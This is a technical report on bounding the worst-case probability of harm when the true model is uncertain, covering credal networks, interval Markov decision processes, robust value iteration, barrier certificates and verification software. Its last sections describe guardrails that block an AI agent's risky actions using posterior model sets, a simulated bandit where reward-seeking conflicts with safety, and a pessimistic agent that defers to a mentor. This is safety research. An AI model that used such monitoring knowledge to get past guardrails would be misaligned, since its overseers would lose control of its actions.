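| Only how much each input can change the area, with McDiarmid's inequality | 66.4% |
| The same information, with the best possible bound | 43.7% |
| The full formula for the area | 37.9% |
| The formula, and a median speed of 2.45 km/s | 30.0% |
| The formula, and uniform distributions for all three inputs | 3.8% |

McDiarmid's inequality is a standard general-purpose bound. The drop from 66.4% to 43.7% comes only from better mathematics, while the further drops come from more information. The last row assumes that the engineer knows the distributions exactly. Owhadi and colleagues argue that the gap between it and the other rows comes from this extra knowledge, not looseness in the method.

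The 37.9% comes from a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by trial and error, and has not been proved to be the maximum. We can check by hand that the worst case is at least that high. In the worst case that the algorithm found, every ball hits head-on at 2.289 km/s, and 62.1% of the plates have the minimum thickness while the rest have the maximum. The formula gives a hole of about 8.85 mm² in the thin plates and none in the thick ones, so the average is 62.1% × 8.85, or 5.5 mm², just enough to satisfy the constraint. This model is therefore in the set, and it fails 37.9% of the time.

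We can get an upper limit on the worst case by dropping the requirement that the inputs be independent. The formula allows no hole larger than about 9.49 mm², so if the average is at least 5.5 mm², the ball must pierce the plate at least 5.5/9.49, or 58.0%, of the time. The probability of failure is therefore at most 42.0%, and the true worst case is between 37.9% and 42.0%. If the safety limit were 40%, the algorithm's answer would not be enough to approve the system.

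The engineer can also use the worst-case model to decide what to measure next. It mixes the thinnest and thickest plates but uses only one speed and one angle, so the engineer should reduce the uncertainty about thickness first. Owhadi and colleagues calculate which experimental results would show that the system is safe, by comparing the results possible if it is safe with those possible if it is not. For a failure limit of 30%, more than 59.9% of shots would have to be faster than 2.45 km/s. For a limit of 10%, the share would have to exceed 90%. These thresholds also come from a search, so the true ones could be higher.

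### Networks of uncertain parts

Engineers often describe a large system as a *Bayesian network*, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. Each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that influence it. A *credal network* replaces these with sets of probabilities. Suppose the mains power fails with probability a, and the cooling fails with probability b if the power is off and c if it is on. Then:

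> P(cooling fails) = ab + (1 − a)c

Let a be between 1% and 2%, b between 10% and 30%, and c between 0.1% and 0.5%. The worst case is at the top of all three ranges and equals 0.6% + 0.49%, or 1.09%.

The formula multiplies unknown probabilities, so the problem is no longer a linear program. The worst case still puts each probability at one end of its range, but which end can depend on the other probabilities. For example, a higher a makes a cooling failure more probable only if b is greater than c. With 30 ranges there are over a billion combinations of ends, and a search that changes one probability at a time can stop at a combination that is not the worst.

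Exact calculation is already hard in some Bayesian networks, but easy in those with a simple enough structure, where an algorithm can deal with one variable at a time and keep a single table of intermediate results. In a credal network, as *CREPO* (2021) explains, the algorithm has to repeat each step for every combination of elements from the different sets.

*Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (da Rocha, 2013) proves that exact calculation is NP-hard even in polytrees, which are networks with at most one path between any two variables. NP-hard means that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2013) proves the same for trees, which are simpler networks,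 if the variables can take three values. For general credal networks, the calculation belongs to a class called NP^PP, where even checking a proposed answer can require adding up an exponential number of cases.

Polytrees in which every variable is yes or no are an exception. According to *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012), exact calculation on them takes only polynomial time. One reason is that the range of probabilities for a yes-or-no variable has two endpoints, whereas a set of distributions over three values can have any number of corners.

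For other networks, engineers can still get a valid bound by relaxing the problem. In the cooling example, a appears twice in the formula. If we let it be 2% in the first term and 1% in the second, which no single model allows, the bound becomes 0.6% + 0.495%, or 1.095%, slightly above the exact 1.09%. In a large network, these excesses can add up until the bound is too high to be useful. Engineers can then split the ranges into smaller pieces, bound each piece separately and take the highest result. This gives a tighter bound but takes more computing time.

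## How is the worst case computed for a system that acts over time?

Most machines run for many steps, and what happens at one step changes the probability of harm at the next. A faulty part, for example, makes an accident more likely until someone repairs it. The methods for a single event still work at each step, but the worst choice of probabilities depends on what can happen later.

A *Markov chain* models a system that acts over time with a list of states and, for each state, a probability distribution over the next state. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) adds a controller that picks an action in each state, and each action has its own distribution over the next state. In an *interval MDP*, the analyst knows only that each of these probabilities lies within an interval. The set of models contains every choice of probabilities from these intervals that gives valid distributions.

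Suppose a machine works on a job until it finishes or causes harm. If it develops a fault, the controller must either continue or call for a repair, which may injure the technician. Each row of the table shows the possible next states.

| State and action | Finished | Normal | Faulty | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, run | 60–90% | – | 10–30% | 1–2% |
| Faulty, continue | 80–98% | – | – | 2–20% |
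| Faulty, repair | – | 50–80% | 15–40% | 2–4% |

The harm event is that the machine, starting from Normal, ever causes harm. The controller picks actions to make harm as improbable as possible, while an imaginary opponent, which researchers call *nature*, picks probabilities from the intervals to make harm as probable as possible. *Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Hahn, Hashemi and colleagues, 2017) defines the controller and nature separately in this way, and nature sees the action before it picks. If the probability of harm stays under the limit against this opponent, it stays under the limit in every model in the set, whether or not the world is actually hostile.

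### The robust Bellman equation

Let V(s) be the worst-case probability of ever reaching harm from state s, and let P(s, a) be the set of distributions allowed for action a in that state. Then V is 1 for Harm, 0 for Finished, and for the other states:

> V(s) = min over a of [ max over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

If the equation has several solutions, the smallest is the right one. In *Robust dynamic programming* (technical report 2002, journal article 2005), Iyengar proved a version for rewards, in which the controller maximizes the reward and nature minimizes it. Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui derived the same equation independently.

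The maximum inside the brackets is a linear program, but Suilen and colleagues describe a quicker way to solve it by sorting. In an example for the repair action, the current values are 100% for Harm, 12% for Faulty and 6% for Normal. Each next state first gets its lower limit of probability, which is 2% for Harm, 15% for Faulty and 50% for Normal. Nature then gives as much of the remaining 33% as possible to the state with the highest value, then to the next highest. Harm rises to its upper limit of 4%, Faulty rises to its upper limit of 40%, and the last 6% goes to Normal, which ends at 56%.

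No other distribution in the intervals is worse, because every state that could take more probability has a lower value than the states already at their upper limits. Sorting also avoids listing the corners of the set. With 21 possible next states, each with a probability between 1/42 and 3/42, there are 3,879,876 corners.

### Value iteration by hand

*Robust value iteration* starts with a guess for V and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. If Normal and Faulty both start at 0%, the first round gives Normal 2%, the upper limit for harm when the machine runs. Faulty gets 4%, because repairing (4%) is better than continuing (20%). The second round gives Normal 2% + 30% × 4%, or 3.2%, and Faulty 4% + 40% × 4% + 56% × 2%, or 6.7%. The table also shows the results when both start at 100%.

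| Round | Normal, from 0% | Faulty, from 0% | Normal, from 100% | Faulty, from 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 6.7% | 8.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 8.5% | 8.0% | 16.5% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 10.4% | 6.5% | 13.9% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 11.7% | 5.7% | 12.1% |
| Limit | 5.6% | 11.9% | 5.6% | 11.9% |

After each round, the figure that started from 0% is the worst-case probability of harm within that many steps, so it is always lower than the worst-case probability of harm at any time. An engineer with a 5% limit who stopped after five rounds would approve a machine whose worst case is 5.6%. The figures that start from 100% are never too low, and after seven rounds they are low enough to prove that the machine meets a 6% limit.

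Starting from above works here because every run eventually ends. In other models, nature may keep the system in a loop forever, and the upper figures can then stay too high however many rounds the computer runs. Bahmani and colleagues therefore multiply the upper figures by a number slightly below 1 in each round and stop when the upper figures meet the lower ones. They calculate the probability of success instead of harm and report the lower figure, so any error is on the safe side.

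A reviewer can check a claimed bound without repeating the iteration. Suppose an engineer claims that the worst case is at most 6% from Normal and 13% from Faulty. The reviewer puts these figures into the right-hand side, with repair as the action, and gets 5.9% and 12.6%. Neither result is higher than the claimed figure, so the claim is correct. The iteration starts at 0%, below the claimed figures, and no round can take it above them.

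The worst case can also change which action is best. Suppose the best estimates of the probability of harm are 1.5% for running the machine, 5% for continuing to run it with a fault and 3% for repairing it. Running leads to a fault 20% of the time, and a repair leaves the machine faulty 25% of the time.

| Policy when faulty | Harm under the best estimates | Worst-case harm |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 2.5% | 8.0% |
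| Repair | 2.8% | 5.6% |

An operator who relied on the estimates would continue, and the machine would fail a 6% limit. Repairing is 0.3 percentage points worse than continuing if the estimates are right, but it lets the machine meet the limit.

### When the same unknown appears twice

The Bellman equation allows a different worst-case model for every state and action. This assumption, called *rectangularity*, can make the bound much too high.

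Suppose a gas leak reaches a village only if the wind blows from the west on the first day and from another direction on the second. The probability of a west wind is p on both days, independently, and p is unknown but lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The probability of harm is therefore p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, when p is 0.5. But the two days are different states of the model, so rectangularity allows p to be 0.9 on the first day and 0.1 on the second. The bound then becomes 0.9 × (1 − 0.1), or 0.81.

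The higher figure, 0.81, is still a valid bound, because letting p differ between days can only raise the worst case. If the climate may change from one day to the next, 0.81 is also the correct worst case. But if p is a fixed property of the place, an operator with a 30% limit who relies on 0.81 would reject a plant that meets the limit.

Splitting the range of p into pieces, as in a credal network, lowers the bound.

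| Pieces | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 8 | 30% |
| 80 | 25.5% |

The operator has to fix the policy before doing this, because a single policy must be safe in every piece. The method also needs a lot of computation when there are many unknowns, since ten pieces for each of six unknowns make a million combinations.

Iyengar described rectangularity as a kind of independence assumption: the choice of model at one step does not limit the choices at later steps. He needed it to prove the Bellman equation, but warned that it is not always appropriate, especially for systems that run without a time limit.

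The worst case can also depend on whether the unknown probabilities stay the same each time the system returns to a state. The machine above, for example, may be faulty several times in one job. Its repair probabilities are unknown but fixed under *static* uncertainty, and can change between visits to the faulty state under *dynamic* uncertainty. Iyengar showed that the worst-case value is the same in both cases if the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently of the others and the controller's policy depends only on the current state. The machine's bound of 5.6% therefore holds in both cases. Suilen and colleagues report that the two worst-case values can differ when the controller cannot observe the state directly.

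A weaker form of rectangularity allows links between actions in the same state. The worst case then depends on whether nature sees the action before it chooses. In the earlier example of a building with two doors and one guard, a break-in is certain in the worst case if the intruder can see where the guard is. If the intruder can't, a guard who picks a door by tossing a coin stops half of all attempts, whatever the intruder does. So the best policy may have to be random, which is never necessary when nature chooses separately for each action.

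### What makes the calculation hard

Wolfram Wiesemann and colleagues showed in 2013 that, for a fixed policy and discounted rewards, the worst case takes polynomial time to compute if the set of models is convex and the transition probabilities in each state can vary independently of those in other states. If the probabilities in one state restrict those in another, the problem is NP-hard even when the set is convex.

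*Parametric* models are a common way to express such links. Each transition probability is a formula in shared unknowns. For the wind, the formulas are p and 1 − p. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) compares how hard it is, under each kind of uncertainty, to check a limit on the probability of reaching a state.

| Set of models | Problem | Difficulty |
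|---|---|---|
| Every probability may differ from its estimate by at most ε | Limit on reaching a state | Polynomial |
| A fixed number of shared unknowns | Limit on reaching a state | In both NP and co-NP |
| Any number of shared unknowns | Limit on reaching a state | As a statement about all real numbers |
| Intervals | Several objectives at once | PSPACE-hard |
| A finite list of MDPs | Reaching a state with certainty in all of them | PSPACE-complete |

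In the second row, yes and no answers both have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, but finding a proof may take a long time. In the third row, Berthon and colleagues turn the question into whether a condition on polynomials holds for all real numbers. Computers can decide this, but often only very slowly. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including all problems in NP.

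Hahn and colleagues proved the result about several objectives. Their example is a robot that should avoid obstacles but also arrive quickly. They approximate the trade-off between the two with a form of value iteration, which avoids the exponential factor that converting the problem into a game would add.

The worst case is harder to compute for a short list of models than for a continuous range, because the worst case cannot mix the models on a list, while the controller can learn during the run which one is right. If a machine has one of two faults and each needs a different repair, the best policy may be to try one repair and watch what happens. That policy depends on the history as well as the current state.

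These results all assume that the controller sees the state, except those for a list of models and for nature's hidden choices. Suilen and colleagues note that finding the best policy with imperfect sensors and no time limit is undecidable, even if every probability is known. Berthon and colleagues make their problem decidable by limiting the controller's memory.

### Formulas and sampled models

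If there are only a few unknowns, software can derive a formula for the probability of harm and then maximize it. For the wind, the formula is p(1 − p), and setting its derivative to zero gives the worst value of p, 0.5.

Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems*, looked for the most damaging change of limited size to the transition probabilities of two communication protocols and of robots moving around a grid. Working from a formula was fast when there were few unknowns, but when there were many, it was faster to recompute the probability for each change they tried. Like other searches that improve a candidate step by step, their optimizer can underestimate the worst case.

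They also distinguish attackers who can only alter existing transitions from those who can add new ones. In a protocol that resends messages after a collision, an attacker of the first kind can make the sender wait longer. An attacker who controls the receiver can also send a false acknowledgement, so the sender never transmits the message. If the model gave the false acknowledgement a probability of zero and the analyst kept it at zero, no range around the original probabilities would include this attack.

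The *scenario approach* requires a probability distribution over the models, but no formula or search for the worst model. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, a drone's crash probability depends on the weather, and the distribution of weather conditions comes from past records. The analyst draws conditions at random and computes the crash probability in each. If the policy was fixed in advance and meets the limit in every sampled condition, the zero-failure rule applies, with models in place of operations. After 1,000 draws without a violation, the analyst can be 95% confident that at most 0.30% of weather conditions violate the limit. If the policy were tuned to the sampled conditions, the analyst would need more samples for the same confidence.

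The guarantee does not cover how badly the remaining 0.30% violate the limit. If the limit is a 1% probability of a crash, the probability on a random day could be as high as 1.3%. If the limit is one in a million, the probability on a random day could still be 0.3%, and reducing the exceptional share to one in a million would take about 3 million draws. If a crash is certain in one weather condition in a thousand, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 draws all miss that condition, although a bound over the whole set would be 100%.

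The scenario approach is therefore closer to the Bayesian average than to a worst-case bound. It suits weather, which varies from day to day and has good records, but not an unknown that stays the same for the whole fleet, where the 0.30% would be the analyst's degree of belief rather than a share of days.

### Continuous systems

The temperature of a reactor can take infinitely many values, so value iteration cannot go through them one at a time. But the reviewer's check on the claimed figures of 6% and 13% extends to continuous states. The engineer looks for a function B, called a *barrier certificate*, that meets three conditions:

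> B(x) ≥ 0 in every state x
>
> B(x) ≥ 1 in every unsafe state
>
> From every safe state x, the average of B at the next step is at most B(x)

The third condition makes B a *supermartingale*, a quantity that never rises on average. Imagine stopping each run as soon as it becomes unsafe. After any number of steps, the average of B is still at most B(x₀), where x₀ is the starting state. But B is at least 1 in the runs that became unsafe and at least 0 in the others, so its average is at least the probability of harm. Therefore:

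> P(harm ever occurs) ≤ B(x₀)

For a set of disturbance distributions, the third condition must hold under every distribution in the set. The same argument then works whichever distribution nature picks at each step, even if it changes its pick every time. If B can rise on average by up to c per step, the bound for n steps is:

> P(harm within n steps) ≤ B(x₀) + cn

Suppose a control system halves a reactor's temperature error at every step, and a random disturbance w then changes the temperature. The next error is x/2 + w, and harm occurs if the error reaches 10°C in either direction. The engineer knows only that w has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of at most 0.2°C at every step, whatever has happened before. Let B(x) = x²/100, which equals 1 at an error of 10°C. Its average at the next step is at most:

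> (x²/4 + 0.04)/100 ≤ B(x) + 0.0004

Starting with no error, the probability of harm within 100 steps is therefore at most 4%.

This bound can hardly be improved without more information. Suppose w is zero 99.96% of the time and otherwise +10°C or −10°C with equal probability. It then has the required mean and standard deviation, and the probability of harm within 100 steps is 3.9%. Over unlimited time, harm would be certain, so only a bound with a time limit is useful here.

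If w had a normal distribution, harm would require an error more than 40 standard deviations from zero. A safer assumption may be that the disturbance can never exceed 2°C, perhaps because the heater is too weak. The error then never exceeds 4°C, because even a 4°C error is halved to 2°C before a disturbance of at most 2°C is added, so harm is impossible. Knowing the heater's maximum power is more useful than estimating the standard deviation precisely.

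Finding a good B is usually much harder than checking one. Engineers often assume that B is a polynomial and have a computer search for the coefficients. A poor choice only makes the bound too high, but the engineer has to prove the third condition for every safe state, not just test it at many of them.

The alternative is to divide the continuous states into regions and build an interval MDP, as Bahmani and colleagues do. The computer can then use value iteration. However, the number of regions grows quickly with the number of variables, just as the number of pieces does for shared unknowns.

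### Software and its limits

PRISM is a widely used *probabilistic model checker*, a program that computes the probability that a model meets a requirement. Its manual page *Uncertain Models* explains that a query for an interval MDP must specify the controller's aim and nature's aim separately. The "minmax" query, in which the controller minimizes the probability of harm and nature maximizes it, gives the worst-case bound. The "minmin" query gives the best case, so using it by mistake could make a dangerous machine look safe.

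The manual's page on the modelling language, also called *Uncertain Models*, warns that when two components of a system move at the same time, PRISM multiplies their intervals as if they were independent. For two safeguards that each fail between 1% and 2% of the time, PRISM would calculate that both fail together between 0.01% and 0.04% of the time. If they share a power supply, the engineer has to add the supply to the model as a separate cause of failure.

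Suilen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that software for these models was still limited, mostly to intervals, and that the field lacked a good set of test problems. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 friendly competition between verification tools. Its category for uncertain models had no performance tests, while the one for several objectives had 66 test problems.

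In September 2026, Bahmani and colleagues reported larger tests, on models of a drone and a space shuttle. The drone models had up to 2,430 states and 14.9 million transitions, and the shuttle models had up to 7,200 states and 6 million transitions. The drone models had many transitions per state because random disturbances can carry the drone from one region to many others. Each job ran on eight processors with 64 GB of memory.

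### Requirements over time and intervals that include zero

Bahmani and colleagues also allow any requirement written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "eventually", so they can check more than whether harm ever occurs. For example, an engineer can require a drone to keep returning to its charging station, or to eventually reach an area and stay there without ever getting stuck. Requirements of the second kind were among the slowest to check.

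Their method translates the requirement into an *automaton*, a small program that tracks the drone's progress. The computer combines the automaton's states with the drone's and calculates the worst case for the pair. For some requirements, such as "eventually stay in the area", the automaton has to guess when the drone has entered the area for the last time, and a wrong guess counts as a failure.

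Whether guessing is safe depends on whether any interval runs from zero to a positive number. Bahmani and colleagues call an interval MDP *stable* if none does. Nature can then make a transition rare but not impossible, so every model in the set has the same possible transitions. The automaton can wait to guess until the drone is in a region that the drone never has to leave. The analyst can therefore use the same automata as for ordinary MDPs, and the rest of the calculation is robust value iteration for reaching a set of good states.

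If an interval includes zero, nature can close a route and reopen it later. Nature could keep the drone in the area until the automaton guesses, then let the drone out. The drone may still meet the requirement, but the guess has failed, so the calculated probability of success is too low. The analyst then needs an automaton that can settle every guess from the past alone, whatever nature does next.

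In a stable model, the best probability of meeting the requirement equals the best probability of reaching a state from which success is certain. Relying on this as a shortcut in other models can fail for the same reason. Bahmani and colleagues give a model with an interval that includes zero, in which one action guarantees a 2/3 probability of success. Nature can keep sending the system back to where it started, but the requirement is also met if that continues forever. A program that searches only for states where success is certain will choose another action, which has a 1/3 probability of success.

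A second algorithm, for stable models, starts with any allowed probabilities, finds the best policy for them, and then changes the probabilities to make success less likely. On a model with 1,600 states, it settled after about five rounds. With exact arithmetic, the final answer is exact. Before the last round, however, the algorithm has not yet found the worst probabilities, so the reported probability of success may be too high. An engineer who has to stop early should therefore use the lower figure from value iteration.

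Whether a model is stable depends partly on how the engineer builds it. An engineer who knows the equations of a linear system can tell which transitions are possible, and with enough samples the intervals for those transitions exclude zero. An engineer who knows only a limit on how fast the system's behaviour changes between nearby states may have to include transitions that nobody has observed, with intervals that start at zero. Bahmani and colleagues tested only stable models, and they note that models learned from experience are naturally stable because they contain only observed transitions. Leaving out unobserved transitions weakens a safety claim, because every model in the set would then be missing any route to harm that has not yet occurred.

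## Can a learning system bound harm from its own posterior?

In the methods so far, an analyst chooses the set of models before a computer looks for the worst case. A system that keeps learning could choose the set itself by keeping the models that its posterior gives enough weight. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that such a set can give an upper limit on the probability of harm under the true model, even when nobody knows which model that is. The paper appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025.

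The bound is intended for a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes and blocks those too likely to cause harm. Nobody can test an agent in every situation it might meet, so the guardrail calculates a new bound for each proposed action. To do this, it needs the posterior weight of every model and the probability of harm each model assigns to the action. The "oracle" in the title is an imagined source of these numbers.

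### A committee of theorists

Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people who each have a different theory of the world (what this report calls a model). All the theories fit the data equally well and one is right, but nobody knows which. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, the one with the right theory may be outvoted. The committee can avoid this by adopting the worst-case bound, which is the highest probability of harm that any member gives.

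In practice, some theories fit the data better than others, so the committee has to decide when a theory is implausible enough to ignore. Suppose there are five models:

| Model | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
| B | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| C | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| D | 4% | 30% | 1.2% |
| E | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |

The last column adds up to the averaged probability of harm, 3.7%. A guardrail that compares this average with a 10% limit approves the action, but one that takes the worst case over all five models gets 90% and blocks it.

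### Independent observations

The simplest case is *i.i.d.* data, in which the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The rule here is to find the model with the highest value of weight times probability of harm, and to use that model's probability of harm as the bound. In the table, that model is D, so the bound is 30%.

Proposition 3.3 states that, with probability 1, this bound is at least as high as the true probability of harm once there are enough observations. The proof uses a 1949 theorem by Joseph Doob, which implies that the true model's weight approaches 1. From some point on, the true model therefore has the largest weight. Let w\* and h\* be its weight and its probability of harm, and let w and h be those of the model that the rule picks. Then:

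> w\* × h ≥ w × h ≥ w\* × h\*

The first step holds because w\* is the largest weight, and the second because the rule picks the largest product. Dividing by w\* gives h ≥ h\*.

The proposition doesn't specify how many observations are enough. The operator can't tell when the true model has the highest posterior probability, because that would require knowing which model is true. If E is true, the 30% bound is far too low, and the operator can't detect the mistake from the table.

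The wait depends on how much the models' predictions differ. If the true value of q for the 100-operation machine is 0.004 and the rival value is 0.002, evidence accumulating at the average rate favours the true value by a factor of 20 after about 3,900 operations. If the rival value is 0.0039, this takes over 2 million operations. Data could never distinguish two models that predict the same observations but give different probabilities of harm, so the proposition assumes that no two models predict the same data.

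In the long run, the averaged probability also approaches the true one. The cautious rule would help most earlier, when nobody can yet tell whether the proposition applies.

### How far the true model can fall

An agent's observations are not i.i.d., because its actions affect what it sees next, so the true model's posterior weight may never approach 1. For example, an agent that never opens a certain door gets no evidence about what is behind it. But the true model's posterior weight is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior weight.

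To see why, let w be the true model's current weight and z the next observation. Let p\*(z) be the probability that the true model gives z, and let m(z) be the average probability of z over all the models, weighted by the posterior. Bayes's rule multiplies w by p\*(z)/m(z), so it multiplies 1/w by m(z)/p\*(z). Since the true model generates z, the average of this last factor is:

> Σ p\*(z) × m(z)/p\*(z) = Σ m(z) ≤ 1

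The sum runs over the observations that are possible under the true model. The quantity 1/w therefore never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale, like the barrier certificate in the previous section. The argument given there shows that such a quantity, if it is never negative, has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. Setting k to 1/δ gives Proposition 4.2:

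> With probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight.

For the 100-operation machine, each of the three values of q had a prior weight of one third. If q is 0.004, there is at least a 95% probability that the weight on 0.004 never falls below 1.7%. About 1,270 harmless operations in a row from the start would push the weight below that level, but such a run has a probability of only 0.6% if q is 0.004.

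Bengio and colleagues also show that no better limit holds in general. Their example uses two models that only the first observation can distinguish. That observation is certain to be a 1 under the false model and has probability δ of being a 1 under the true model. If a 1 appears, the true model's weight drops and never recovers, because both models give the same probabilities for all later observations. If the true model's prior is 1% and δ is 5%, its weight drops to 0.05%, almost exactly δ times the prior.

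### From weights to a bound on harm

Suppose the true model's weight is at least δ times its prior. Then w\*/(δ × prior) is at least 1, and multiplying h\* by it cannot make h\* smaller. Nobody knows the product w\* × h\*, but it cannot exceed the largest product of weight and harm over all the models. Proposition 4.3 follows:

> h\* ≤ (largest weight × harm) / (δ × prior weight of the true model)

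In the example, the largest product is 1.2%. If the true model has a prior weight of 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the bound is 0.012/0.005, or 240%, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 100% anyway.

Proposition 4.5 gives a much better bound by dropping improbable models and taking the ordinary worst case over the rest. The guardrail sorts the models by weight, adds up the weights in that order, and keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the running total, where α is between 0 and 1.

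| Model | Weight | Running total | Weight ÷ running total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 1 | 1% |
| B | 25% | 85% | 0.29 | 2% |
| C | 10% | 95% | 0.11 | 5% |
| D | 4% | 99% | 0.04 | 30% |
| E | 1% | 100% | 0.01 | 90% |

With α at 0.05, the guardrail keeps A, B and C, and the bound is 5%. Lowering α to 0.03 adds D and raises the bound to 30%. At 0.005, the guardrail keeps all five, and the bound is 90%.

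The proposition requires α to be less than δ times the true model's prior weight. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's weight stays above α. When it does, the true model always passes the test, because the running total never exceeds 100%. The worst case over the set is therefore never below the true probability of harm. If the true model's prior weight is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.005, so the theorem supports only the 90% bound.

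The same proof works for a simpler rule that keeps every model with a weight of at least α. But that rule could leave the set empty if the posterior were spread thinly over thousands of models. The running-total rule always keeps the top model, and its set is also finite. With α at 0.005 and a top model with 60% of the posterior, the set can contain at most 102 models.

For the 100-operation machine at 95% confidence, the rule drops q = 0.004 after about 1,270 harmless operations, and the bound for the next 100 falls from 33.0% to 18.1%. An ordinary confidence set drops 0.004 after about 750. The rule takes longer, but its 95% confidence still holds if the operator checks the posterior set after every operation and stops whenever the result looks good. An operator who did this with ordinary 95% confidence sets could be wrong much more than 5% of the time.

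### How small α has to be

Nobody knows the true model's prior weight, so the designer has to assume a lower bound for it, which could be tiny. Suppose the models are computer programs and the prior halves with each extra bit of length. A true model 100 bits long then has a prior weight of about 8 × 10^−31, and at 95% confidence α has to be below 4 × 10^−32. With α that small, the guardrail would keep almost any model that the data did not flatly contradict.

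The designer also has to choose δ to suit the overall claim. If the guardrail approves only actions with a bound of at most C, the probability of any harm in n actions is at most:

> δ + n × C

With δ at 5%, nobody can claim an overall probability of harm below 5%, however strict C is. A claim of one in a million requires δ to be below one in a million, and α to be below one in ten million if the true model had a prior of 0.1. The chance that the argument was unsound limited the particle-collider claims in the same way.

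### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated slot machine with 10 arms (a *bandit* problem). The agent can see which of 10 features each arm has. Some features raise the reward, but the agent doesn't know which. An arm's average reward is the number of such features it has, and each reward varies around this average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of reward-raising features is a model, and all models start with equal weight.

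The bandit explodes if a single reward exceeds a threshold, which is roughly the average reward one would expect from the best arm. The agent favours arms it expects to give high rewards, which are also the most likely to cause an explosion. Bengio and colleagues chose this design to imitate situations where safety conflicts with a goal such as profit. An episode lasts up to 25 steps but ends early if the bandit explodes or the guardrail blocks every arm.

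They ran 10,000 episodes with four types of guardrail and several limits on the probability of an explosion at each step:

| Guardrail | Explosions and reward |
|---|---|
| True model (possible only in a simulation) | Almost no explosions at low limits, many at a 10% limit |
| Averaged probability | No explosions at low limits, frequent ones at higher limits, and usually less reward than with the true model |
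| Rule for i.i.d. data | Few explosions and little reward |
| Posterior set, α near 0 | Few explosions and little reward, even at higher limits |
| Posterior set, middling α | Similar to the averaged probability, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Posterior set, α near 1 | Frequent explosions, with more reward up to a point |

Even a guardrail that uses the true model allows many explosions at a 10% limit, because the limit applies to each step. If every step had a 10% probability of an explosion, 93% of full episodes would end in one. Raising α lets the agent take more risks and get more reward, but at the 10% limit and a high α, explosions happen so early that the reward falls again.

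The posterior set did not clearly outperform the average at any α, so the reason to use it is the guarantee. Each model has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.00005, and above about 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. With α at 0.00005, the set initially contains all 1,024 models, including the one in which every feature pays, which gives each arm its highest possible probability of exploding. If this blocks every arm, the episode ends before the agent can learn that most of the models are wrong.

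In a separate test, the agent picked arms at random while Bengio and colleagues recorded how often the bound was at least as high as the true probability. At larger values of α, the bound was high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a 50% probability of exploding, it was usually too low when α was large. The high overall success rate came from less dangerous arms, where a mistake matters less.

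### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had earlier taken the worst case over the models with the highest posterior probability to design an agent that avoids catastrophes nobody has described to it. They object that robust planning methods such as Iyengar's assume approximate knowledge of the transition probabilities in every state. Getting that knowledge would require observing the failures that the method is meant to prevent.

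Their agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It ranks its models by posterior weight and keeps the fewest top models whose combined weight exceeds β. With the five models above, a β of 0.9 keeps three, 0.97 keeps four and 0.995 keeps all five. The agent then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over the models it kept.

An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a person or a trusted program. At each step, the agent draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its posterior and calculates how much reward the mentor would get. It lets the mentor act if that reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by a random margin, or if its own worst-case reward is zero. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it lets the mentor act approaches zero.

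The safety proof uses an imaginary copy of the true model. Let E be any event that a computer could recognize within a certain amount of time and memory. The copy agrees with the true model until E happens, after which the reward is zero forever. No data can separate the two before E happens, so the ratio of the copy's weight to the true model's stays at its initial value, c. As long as the copy is in the set, any policy that causes E immediately has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will choose something else or ask the mentor. The supermartingale argument then gives:

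> P(the agent is ever the first to cause E) ≤ (1 − β) / (c × prior weight of the true model)

If the true model has a prior of 0.1 and c is 0.01, β must be at least 0.99995 to bring this down to 5%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first and using the resulting posterior as the new prior, which could give the true model much more weight.

Nobody has to tell the agent what E is. However, the theorem only covers events that have never happened before, and it does not stop the mentor from causing one. The agent also does not become a copy of the mentor as β approaches 1. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives a reward of 1/2, the agent will learn to choose the better action more than half the time, whatever β is.

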